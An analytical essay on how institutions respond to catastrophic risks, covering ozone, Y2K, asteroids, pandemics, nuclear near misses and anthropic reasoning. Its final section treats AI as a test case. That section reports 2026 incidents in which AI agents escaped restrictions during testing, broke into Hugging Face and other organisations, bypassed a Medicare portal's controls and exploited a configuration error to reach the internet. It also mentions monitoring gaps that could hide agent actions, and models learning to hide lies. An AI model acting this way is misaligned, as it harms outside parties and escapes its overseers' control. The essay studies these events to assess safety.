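Climate change and ozone loss are both caused by long-lasting gases that many countries release. In both cases, rich countries caused most of the early damage and future generations face the worst of it. Yet almost every country joined and complied with the Montreal Protocol on ozone, while the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and several countries that joined it missed their targets.

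Sunstein explains the difference mainly by each treaty's costs and benefits to the United States. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them about $3.6 trillion in benefits. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. It therefore had reason to act whatever other countries did, so the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by leaving the work to the others.

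By contrast, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it benefits of about $12 billion. Better enforcement could not have fixed this, because on such estimates the country would have lost even if everyone had complied. China, whose emissions were growing fast, had no obligation to cut them. Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures, but he claims that officials believed something like them.

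Britain's behaviour supports him. Orszag and Dinan (2008) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was reluctant to limit ozone-depleting substances but supported limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse. If one country simply cared more about the environment, we would expect it to have led both times. Britain earned a lot of foreign currency from exporting CFCs, and one of the world's largest producers was British.

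The two problems also differed in other ways. People could easily imagine skin cancer, and the image of a "hole" in a protective shield was vivid. Companies had substitutes almost ready. Magraw (2008), a lawyer who replied to Sunstein, objected that far more activities cause climate change, so the remedies have to be much broader, and that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to it. With only two treaties to compare, any of these differences could explain the result.

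Pandemics show that Sunstein's main condition, a favourable balance of national costs and benefits, is not enough. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, the United States would gain even if it paid for pandemic prevention by itself, just as it gained from cutting CFCs, but Congress did not fund the package. With ozone, consumers had already changed their habits and a large company expected to profit from the remedy. Pandemic prevention had no comparable group of customers, and companies earned little from preparing for a disease that might never appear.

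Since Sunstein wrote, cheaper technology has given companies a financial reason to cut emissions, which Kyoto could not do. The price of solar electricity fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and many companies now build solar farms simply because they are profitable. The price fell partly because a few countries had subsidised solar panels when they were still expensive, so this was not entirely a default response. In Germany, a small group of members of parliament pushed through the law that did most to create the market, and their targeted effort changed the incentives of people who may never have thought about the climate.

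Action on climate change has not been enough to meet the goals governments set. MIRI's 2014 essay quotes David Victor, a professor of international relations, who thought the measures needed to stop warming at 2°C were "so heroic that we're not going to see them". Warming is projected to reach 2.8°C under current policies, which is consistent with his view.

### Were the year-2000 repairs necessary?

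Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971. Most organisations did nothing until the 1990s, partly because managers expected to replace their old systems in time. The consultant Peter de Jager then publicised the problem, and regulators began to ask companies what they were doing about it.

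Very little went wrong when the Y2K bug struck on 1 January 2000. The American military lost some satellite intelligence for a few days. In Britain, a faulty laboratory computer gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome. People who think forecasters are too gloomy often cite Y2K as a disaster that hard work prevented, while others remember it as an expensive false alarm.

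The quiet new year does little to settle this, because both sides would have predicted it once the repairs were complete. Places that did few repairs provide better evidence. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries such as Italy and South Korea, along with many schools and small businesses, started late, spent much less and had few serious problems. He concluded that many organisations could have waited for minor systems to fail and then repaired them.

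Engineers who worked on the repairs reply that they found faults that would have stopped important systems. They also point out that late starters benefited from others' work, since a software company that repaired a program for an American bank could send the same repair to an Italian one. Some countries also relied less on old computers. The comparison therefore shows that some of the spending was probably unnecessary, but it can't show that all of it was.

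Most of the response to the Y2K bug came from ordinary self-interest, though campaigners and officials got it started sooner. A bank that fixed its computers was protecting its own business. It could test the fix beforehand by changing the date on its machines, and it knew exactly when the danger would arrive. Few catastrophic risks have any of these advantages.

### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues argued that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. A small group of astronomers then spent years persuading others that the same could happen again. Congress asked NASA to study the threat, and in 1992 a committee led by the astronomer David Morrison proposed a search for dangerous asteroids. Two years later, people around the world watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter and leave marks as large as the Earth.

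In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km within ten years. It reached the goal by 2011, about three years late. None of those it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The search cost only about $4 million a year for much of that time.

In 2005 Congress set a harder target: to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres by the end of 2020. It provided little extra money, and NASA missed the target. In 2025 astronomers still knew of fewer than half of them. NASA planned to launch NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed for the task, in 2027. An asteroid of this size could destroy a large city or a region, but would be very unlikely to end civilisation. The successful survey of larger asteroids therefore dealt with most of the catastrophic risk.

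In 2022 NASA also tested a way to deflect asteroids by crashing its DART spacecraft into a small one, which cut the time it took to orbit a larger asteroid by about half an hour. In early 2025 the estimated chance that another asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero as astronomers measured its path more precisely.

Muehlhauser's argument for hope used asteroids as an example of how elites respond to visible dangers. But elites might not have noticed this danger for many years without the astronomers' campaign. The case is encouraging for targeted effort, since a few dozen specialists with a cheap and uncontroversial plan got most of what they wanted. They had no industry to fight, because nobody made money from asteroids.

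### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

In 1992 the American Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, warned in a report on emerging infections that the country had become complacent about new diseases. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh describes the later outbreaks of SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings, and says many rich countries were still unprepared in early 2020.

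After SARS, governments revised the International Health Regulations, which since 2007 have required countries to report dangerous outbreaks. But planning did not reliably protect people. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a comparison of 195 countries, rated the United States and Britain the best prepared in the world. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked far below them.

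Vaccines were the great success of the response to COVID-19. Scientists designed the first ones within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators approved them before the end of 2020. Much of this was a default response, because companies expected profits and governments were desperate. But it also depended on earlier work that attracted little commercial interest. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which a few governments and charities founded in 2017 to develop vaccines against neglected threats, was funding work on the new vaccines by January 2020.

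The experience of COVID-19, which killed about 15 million people in its first two years by the World Health Organization's estimate, was not enough to make governments fund adequate preparation for another pandemic. In 2022 the organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost about $31 billion a year, about $10 billion more than countries were likely to provide. Donors created a Pandemic Fund, but by 2025 it had raised only a fraction of one year's shortfall.

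In May 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but they left the hardest question, how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, to an annex that negotiators had yet to write. The United States, which had announced it was leaving the organization, did not take part. That August the American government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that scientists had designed fastest in 2020. The world therefore has better vaccine technology than it had in 2019, but at least one important country has become less politically committed to using it.

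### Nuclear weapons

The Franck Report of June 1945, written by some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb, warned that using it unannounced could start an arms race. Governments did not prevent the race, and the world's stock of warheads reached about 70,000 in 1986 before falling to roughly 12,000.

The most important precautions were taken after a scare. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Their leaders had come close to war and needed little persuasion to set up the hotline. The test ban owed more to campaigners, including scientists who had publicised the health effects of radioactive fallout and others who met Soviet colleagues privately to discuss how to detect tests.

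The restraints on nuclear weapons have since weakened. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Deterrence, in which each side fears the other's retaliation, may have done more than any treaty to prevent war. If so, self-interest has reduced the risk of war, but it also gives each country a reason to keep the weapons that make nuclear war possible.

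### Mirror bacteria

The other dangers, or at least the products that caused them, already existed when people gave the warnings. Scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them.

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth uses only one form of each main type. Its proteins consist of "left-handed" building blocks, and its DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

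In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a complete mirror bacterium could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to detect a mirror version. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria would have the same difficulty. If the organism could find enough food, it might spread widely and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try and that funders not pay for it. They did not propose stopping research on mirror-image molecules in general.

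Some signatories of the warning about mirror cells had worked towards creating them. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project. The warning was more credible because these signatories were advising against their own work.

Institutions responded quickly compared with the other cases. In 2025 scientists and officials discussed the danger at conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit, organised much of the discussion. But these recommendations are not binding, and some chemists worry that restrictions could spread to harmless and useful work.

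Almost all of this was targeted effort, since no company or voter was demanding action on an organism that did not exist. The effort was easier because no industry depends on mirror bacteria yet and nobody loses much by giving them up. Restraint will be harder if useful research on mirror-image molecules makes the organism feasible to build, or if a government suspects that a rival is building one.

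### What survival can prove

Humanity's survival so far is hard to use as evidence that past dangers were small or that people handled them well, because anyone alive to examine the record will find that humanity survived, whether the risk was low or the survivors were lucky. This is a selection effect, in which the way people come to see evidence limits what they can see.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this filter makes people underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes such as asteroid strikes and the eruptions of supervolcanoes. Suppose that in some long period an eruption has probability P, and that humanity has probability Q of surviving it. Among the histories in which people are still alive at the end, the proportion with an eruption is:

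PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Their example sets P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. The formula then gives 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.09. Survivors would find an eruption in one history out of 11, although the true chance was one in two. Someone who treated the observed frequency as the true probability would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we can draw no confidence at all from history about events that would certainly kill everyone. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the region of events that people could not have survived to observe.

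The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors on a dangerous planet would see eruptions at less than the true rate, but a dangerous planet is also much less likely to have survivors. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one if the record is long enough.

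A worked example shows the cancellation. Imagine a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2, and a million safer ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both kinds, each eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. After 11 periods the numbers are:

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| Still have life | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Still have life and have had exactly one eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

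People who find exactly one eruption in their planet's past should believe that the rate is 1 in 11, exactly the frequency they observe, because safer planets with this record outnumber dangerous ones by about 72 to 1. About 39% of the dangerous planets that still have life have this record, compared with 10% of the safer ones, so anyone who considered only these percentages would wrongly conclude that the true rate was probably 1 in 2.

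Thomas compares the mistake to ignoring how common a disease is when reading a medical test. He also argues that the danger of dying makes no difference to the reasoning. In his example, someone tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is fair, near a dog that sometimes barks at heads. If the dog never barks, that suggests there were few heads. But once the person has counted the heads, the dog's silence adds no evidence about whether the coin is fair. Similarly, once people have counted the eruptions in their past, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that none was fatal.

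The coin-tosser could have heard a bark, but people on Earth could not have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas argues that this difference does not matter by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and would have seen its destruction. The Martian can infer from a long quiet history that eruptions are rare. A human with the same records has the same evidence, so the human should draw the same conclusion. Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) makes a similar point about observers who would see a blue sky only if their planet had suffered few catastrophes. These observers can learn nothing about the risk from the colour of the sky that they could not already learn from the historical record.

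The reply rests on an assumption about how to reason when the number of people who ever live depends on chance. Thomas admits that this assumption will be controversial. In Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), an online discussion of the paper, the commenter Trammell tested the two best-known rules for such cases. In his simplest example, the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50% or 10% a year. After one year of survival, both rules lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that one of the rules gives about 39% instead if there is a second planet. Survival is still evidence under both rules that the risk is the lower one, and Trammell attributed the small difference to a separate puzzle.

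Thomas has the better argument, and it makes humanity's long history somewhat reassuring again. He discusses a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, which took humanity to be about 200,000 years old. Surviving that long would be about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 100 million than if it were 7 in 100,000. Most of that time passed before anyone knew about asteroids or viruses, so humanity's survival is strong evidence that natural extinctions are rare, but it isn't evidence about the competence of institutions.

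We also can't use humanity's 200,000-year record of surviving volcanoes to judge dangers that people have only just created, such as mirror bacteria. Ćirković and colleagues make this point themselves, and Thomas's criticism doesn't undermine it.

### What nuclear near misses can tell us

Nuclear war lies between these extremes. About 77 years have passed without one since a second country tested a bomb. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would be only about 2%. At 1% a year it would be 46%, and at 0.1% it would be 93%. This record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. That difference matters because a yearly risk of 1% means a 63% chance of nuclear war over the next century, while 0.1% means a chance of less than 10%.

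Selection effects are a smaller problem here than people often suppose. Most experts expect many people to survive a nuclear war, and the survivors could write about it. Even by the anthropic shadow formula, if P were 0.5 and Q were 0.9, the record would understate the risk by only about 5%.

Near misses are informative because they are more common than wars. In October 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface, is said to have talked its captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1979 a training tape made American computers show a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

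Suppose there have been ten such incidents in 77 years. If each had a 10% chance of ending in war, the yearly risk from them would be about 1.3%, and the chance of surviving all ten would be about 35%. If each had a 1% chance, the yearly risk would be 0.13%. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of surviving all ten would have been about 1 in 1,000. A long list of escapes therefore shows that dangerous situations are common, but also suggests that most were less likely to end in war than they sound.

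To narrow the range further, researchers have to study each incident and ask what else would have had to fail for war to follow. Petrov's superiors might have doubted the alarm even if he had believed it. On the submarine, there may have been nobody else to stop the captain. These details show where the protection was weak, which a count of peaceful years can't do. The list of incidents is also incomplete, since governments kept several secret for decades. People can also mistake a lucky escape for proof of safety.

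The same method works for extinction. Nobody is left to observe a catastrophe that kills everyone, but if such catastrophes were common, people would expect to find traces of others that killed nearly everyone. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) considers using these near misses to estimate the size of the anthropic shadow. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* thought the shadow argument was weak when applied to asteroids and supervolcanoes, because science knows of few near misses, if any. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago was one, and that it may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. More recent research has cast doubt on that.

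### Why a hand-picked list supports either side

Societies dealt with damage to the ozone layer, the year-2000 fault and the threat from large asteroids. They failed to deal with COVID-19, climate change and the collapse of major fisheries, despite plenty of warning. These examples don't show how often societies succeed, because optimists and pessimists can each choose the cases that support their view.

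Small societies offer more failures to study, because outsiders survive to describe them. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture retells two from Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*. The Norse in Greenland kept raising cattle as the climate cooled and eventually disappeared, while the Inuit nearby lived well by fishing and hunting. On Easter Island, Diamond says, people cut down the trees they needed for canoes, though later researchers have disputed his account. But Diamond chose these societies because they had collapsed, so we can't use them to estimate how often societies ignore a danger until it is too late.

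How people remember warnings also distorts the lists. Pessimists forget dangers that were easily prevented, because these soon look as if they were never serious. Optimists may still count a danger that was never real as a success. Some cases can go on either list. Preparation for pandemics failed, but vaccine research succeeded. Nobody stopped the nuclear arms race, but it has not led to a nuclear war.

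A list of six or seven cases is also too short to show which features matter. In the ozone case, the harm was vivid, substitutes were cheap, there were few producers, and the most powerful country stood to benefit greatly. All four features may have been essential, or only one. Sunstein's comparison is more useful than most because it leads to a prediction that other cases can contradict, as pandemics did.

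As with unused remedies, a fairer test needs a list made by people who didn't know the outcomes. Researchers could take every global danger that scientific academies listed in, say, 1975, and find out which were real, which institutions dealt with them and who pushed for action. The list would include warnings that people have since forgotten. It would still cover only dangers that somebody had noticed, and it would contain no case in which failure had killed everyone.

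## Artificial intelligence as a test of the default response

Artificial intelligence is a fairer test than a list of past risks, because several researchers said how they expected developers to behave before there was much behaviour to observe. In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, interviewed people who thought that AI would probably be safe by default. They could not have fitted their views to the events of 2026, when AI systems broke into other organisations' computers and developers had to decide how to respond.

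### Why Rohin Shah was optimistic

One of them was Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, who now leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed that the probability of things going well by default was "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe", but added that 90% felt far too confident.

Shah's main reason was that he expected progress to be gradual. AI systems would then fail in survivable ways before they could fail in ways that killed everyone, and researchers would study and correct the early failures. He gave the example of fairness, which researchers studied extensively once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

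He used "gradual" to mean that people would work with a system twice as capable as a human before they met one three or four times as capable, even if the steps came quickly. He could hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, since they would otherwise switch it off. In that case, he would be surprised if no weaker system had tried to deceive anyone first.

He also had technical reasons, which he held less firmly. More capable systems might use concepts closer to human ones, which would make them easier to inspect. Trained systems also looked to him like collections of rules of thumb, whereas many arguments for danger assume a machine that pursues one fixed objective. He said this mostly made him doubt those arguments and gave him little positive reason to expect safety.

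Shah was far more pessimistic about sudden progress. If the best AI went from below human level to much smarter than any person in a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more, though he trusted this number even less than the others.

Together, the estimates imply that he thought a sudden jump unlikely. Let s be its probability, and suppose for illustration that gradual progress still carries a 5% risk. A total risk of 10% then requires:

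0.7s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.1

This gives s ≈ 0.08. Even if gradual progress were perfectly safe, s would be at most about 0.14. Someone who shared Shah's other views but thought sudden and gradual progress equally likely would put the total risk at about 38%. People can therefore disagree widely about whether AI is safe by default almost entirely because they disagree about how suddenly it will progress.

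### What the 90% referred to

People have described Shah's number in ways that differ in meaning. The interviewer asked him how likely things were to go well "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, reported his answer in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* as a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. In his own summary of the interviews, Shah described it as the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe without additional intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. AI Impacts used the narrowest wording, which covers only human extinction caused by AI systems working against people in pursuit of their own goals.

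Shah later said that he preferred the narrowest version. It leaves out terrorists who use AI to make weapons, and an economy in which people slowly hand control to machines without anybody deceiving them. In the interview, he had described the second as possible. He also said that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95%.

Interpreting Shah's 90% estimate requires care about the baseline as well as the outcome. Shah said he had imagined that the AI safety field vanished but its existing research remained, along with conscientious AI researchers it had never influenced. This is close to the ordinary-motives baseline, plus whatever targeted effort had achieved by 2019. A reader who takes the 90% as the chance that AI will turn out well overall is more optimistic than Shah was, and even his narrower claim leaves a 10% chance of extinction.

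### Whether racing pays

Many people who worry about AI expect developers to cut corners for fear of losing to a rival. Shah expected less of this than most safety researchers did. He argued that a developer who races a little faster gains a little more influence over the future but makes extinction a little more likely, and extinction would kill the developer too. He thought this was a bad trade for everyone, so each developer would choose caution even without an agreement. He also doubted that anyone could "win" the race at a definite moment, because a lead in AI would shift the balance of power only gradually.

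Whether the trade is bad depends on how much a developer minds losing. Suppose, for illustration, that two developers each have a 50% chance of winning, and that one can raise its chance to 60% by skipping safety work. It values winning at 1, extinction at 0 and a rival's victory at 0.8. Without racing, and ignoring other dangers, it expects 0.9. If racing adds a probability r of extinction, it expects:

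(1 − r) × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.92 × (1 − r)

Racing is then worthwhile only if r is below about 2%. But if the developer values a rival's victory at 0.2, perhaps because it expects the rival to abuse the technology, racing is worthwhile until r reaches about 12%. Two developers who see each other as a menace could both accept a large risk of extinction, and if both raced, neither would gain an advantage.

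Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect. A developer who thinks the danger is a tenth of its true size would race in the milder case even if r were really 20%. Shah said he would worry more if racing offered a larger prize, or if people still disagreed about the danger when powerful AI arrived.

### Treating causes or symptoms

The other interviewees had different reasons for optimism. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher, thought there was only about a 10% chance that the safety problem was as hard as MIRI suggested. He expected researchers to solve it eventually and thought they were neglecting it because the work still seemed premature. But he also thought the field was not concentrating on building safe and reliable systems, and more arms-race behaviour would have made him more worried. AI Impacts also spoke to Christiano, who thought extra work could halve a risk of about 10%, and to the economist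 Robin Hanson, who feared that early alarms would teach people to ignore later ones.

Critics of this optimism expect developers to treat the symptoms of a problem and carry on. For example, a developer might punish a model whenever it is caught lying and end up with one whose lies are harder to detect. According to Shah, MIRI expected trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work. He recognised that this was probably the main disagreement and didn't know why people's intuitions about it differed so much. His fairness example is consistent with either view, because extensive research on a problem does not show that anyone has solved it.

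The career advice charity 80,000 Hours published a new interview with Shah in June 2026. He still thought that disastrous misalignment, in which AI systems pursue harmful goals of their own, was plausible but unlikely. Companies train models on tasks that last weeks at most, so he expected the models to learn to grab short-term rewards rather than make long-term plans to take over the world. He took little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because they were too weak to pose the problems that worried him. He also accepted that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed at something worse. A safety method would then have to keep working beyond the point where anyone had tested it.

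His account of life inside a company gives the critics some support. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. If a problem appears after release, engineers mostly adjust filters outside the model, because changing the model itself is difficult. Filters may be enough for many problems, but they don't fix the cause.

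Shah thinks outsiders should treat AI companies as if they were apathetic, because they care about safety but are too busy to do most of what they could. His own team can only advise, and the chief executive can overrule it. He reported that when DeepMind surveyed its researchers about what had changed their minds on safety, all but one named an improvement in AI's capabilities. This suggests that concern grows with capability, as optimists expect, although years of arguments and warnings seem to have persuaded few of those researchers.

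In an interview recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, was less confident than Shah. As Reed summarises it, Irving thought companies' alignment plans might work, but saw no compelling evidence that the plans would keep working through the transition to superhuman AI, which he thought could arrive within two or three years.

### Slow adoption

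Shah's optimism rests mainly on the people who build AI, while that of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rests on how the rest of society adopts it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI with electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, banks and governments would have to change how they work. This would give institutions time to learn from accidents.

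They also doubted that anyone would give great power to an unproven system. A company would want to see an AI perform well at minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system with dangerous goals would probably reveal them before it could do much harm.

The incidents of 2026 count against part of this argument. The AI systems acted during training or testing, before any customer had adopted them, and nobody had chosen to trust them with the computers they entered. Slow adoption by hospitals does not slow what happens inside a developer's laboratory. Shah likewise told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned model could cause trouble more easily inside the company, where it has many permissions, than outside.

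AI companies can also adopt AI much faster than hospitals can. Christiano now expects much faster progress in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research, according to 80,000 Hours. If he is right, the most dangerous systems could improve quickly while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about most of the economy, so their argument is more reassuring about dangers from widespread use than about those that begin in the laboratory.

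### Predictions and events

These views lead to different predictions about what happens as AI improves.

| | Optimists expect | Pessimists expect |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Small failures come to light early | Many failures stay hidden |
| Speed | Developers respond within weeks or months | Developers carry on as before |
| Repair | Similar failures stop | Similar failures recur |
| Competition | Developers accept costly delays | Developers drop precautions to keep up |
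| Rules | Binding rules arrive in time | Rules are voluntary or late |

Nobody wrote the predictions down in this form in 2019, and anyone who does so now may be tempted to choose standards that suit the result. But Shah said in 2019 that evidence about how AI researchers handle problems could change his mind, and a lot of such evidence appeared in 2026. His later interview predates that evidence. Wiblin, who conducted it, says 80,000 Hours recorded it on 4 December 2025.

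The most serious known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). Many of the agents escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
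| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training | 36 |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some training too | 49 |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI model gets limited internet access | 69 |
| 25 September at the latest | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 74 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | 78 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | 80 |
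| 3 December | Officials and companies set dates for carrying out the accord | 143 |

### How much came to light

The break-in became public within days, as optimists would hope, but Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then began a broad review of what its models had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One agent had bypassed controls on the Australian government's Medicare statistics site and opened non-public files, though The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) says that no patient records were found. Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) notes another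 case, in which agents altered a third party's database.

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against AI agents, has counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold has a commercial interest in the problem, but its figures may understate the delay because they exclude undisclosed incidents. Outsiders can see that something is wrong but usually learn too little to judge whether the developer has fixed it.

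The lesson of the Hugging Face case is also unclear. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. This resembles the short-sighted pursuit of reward that Shah had predicted, and is much less alarming than a plan to seize power. But many agents worked together to attack an outside company without anyone telling them to, so even the milder explanation involves a serious loss of control.

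### How quickly developers acted, and whether it worked

OpenAI announced its first pause 36 days after the break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the break-in and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities as the reasons. OpenAI promised to secure its research systems, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more work on alignment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety. Anthropic, whose own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

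This was very fast by the standards of past risks. Congress took about seventeen months to act after the Exxon Valdez spill. Even if a hazard doubles every four months, it grows by only about 23% in 36 days. A company can act faster than a legislature because a few managers can stop a training run without persuading anyone else.

The first response did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI had promised better security, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained it, paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay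 within its authorised limits.

The September escape was much smaller than the first and may have had a different cause, so it does not show that OpenAI had only patched the symptoms in August. But the company had evidently not found every weakness that mattered. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said that they had found several more in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this. The review came before the autumn's repairs, so we can't judge from it whether those repairs worked.

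The number of incidents that companies disclose is also hard to interpret. It can rise because agents are behaving worse, because companies are running more agents, or because companies have started looking for incidents. OpenAI's notices to over 100 organisations followed a deliberate search, so they are partly a sign of a better response.

### Whether rivals make developers less careful

The pauses show that competition does not rule out all caution. OpenAI stopped valuable training twice and gave up a product launch, although no law required it to. But the September pause lasted at most 11 days, so OpenAI lost little of its lead. In the racing example, a short pause hardly changes the chance of winning. As of December 2026, no leading developer is on record as having waited many months while a rival overtook it.

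In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped this promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Six months later it paused some training even though it no longer promised to, so a developer that weakens its commitment to pause may still do so.

Before this change, Shah had argued that such promises don't bind companies, noting that Anthropic had already softened earlier wording. He didn't think this was bad, because experts' views on what is safe keep changing. A few years earlier, many had wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with safety research. Many now want to remove that writing from training data, partly because a model might learn from it how to evade safeguards. A company that had bound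 itself to the earlier advice would have made its models less safe. This is a good objection to detailed technical promises, but a weaker one to a promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate, because that promise lets the company choose the safeguards.

If unilateral promises fail because rivals might not keep them, a common rule could help. Shah prefers industry standards to measures a company has to take alone. But people would have to agree that the danger is serious enough, and he named disagreement about this as the biggest obstacle to a worldwide pause.

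### An accord without enforcement

The American government relied mostly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, 78 days after the break-in, six leading companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

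Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. It also doesn't appear to apply to companies that did not sign it. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which had 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study risks from hacking, biology and loss of control over models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). RedState, a conservative site that supports the administration, also noted that Trump did not want to slow the industry during a race with China.

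The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January. If the companies keep to this timetable, auditors will be in place less than six months after the break-in, though missing a date would not break any law.

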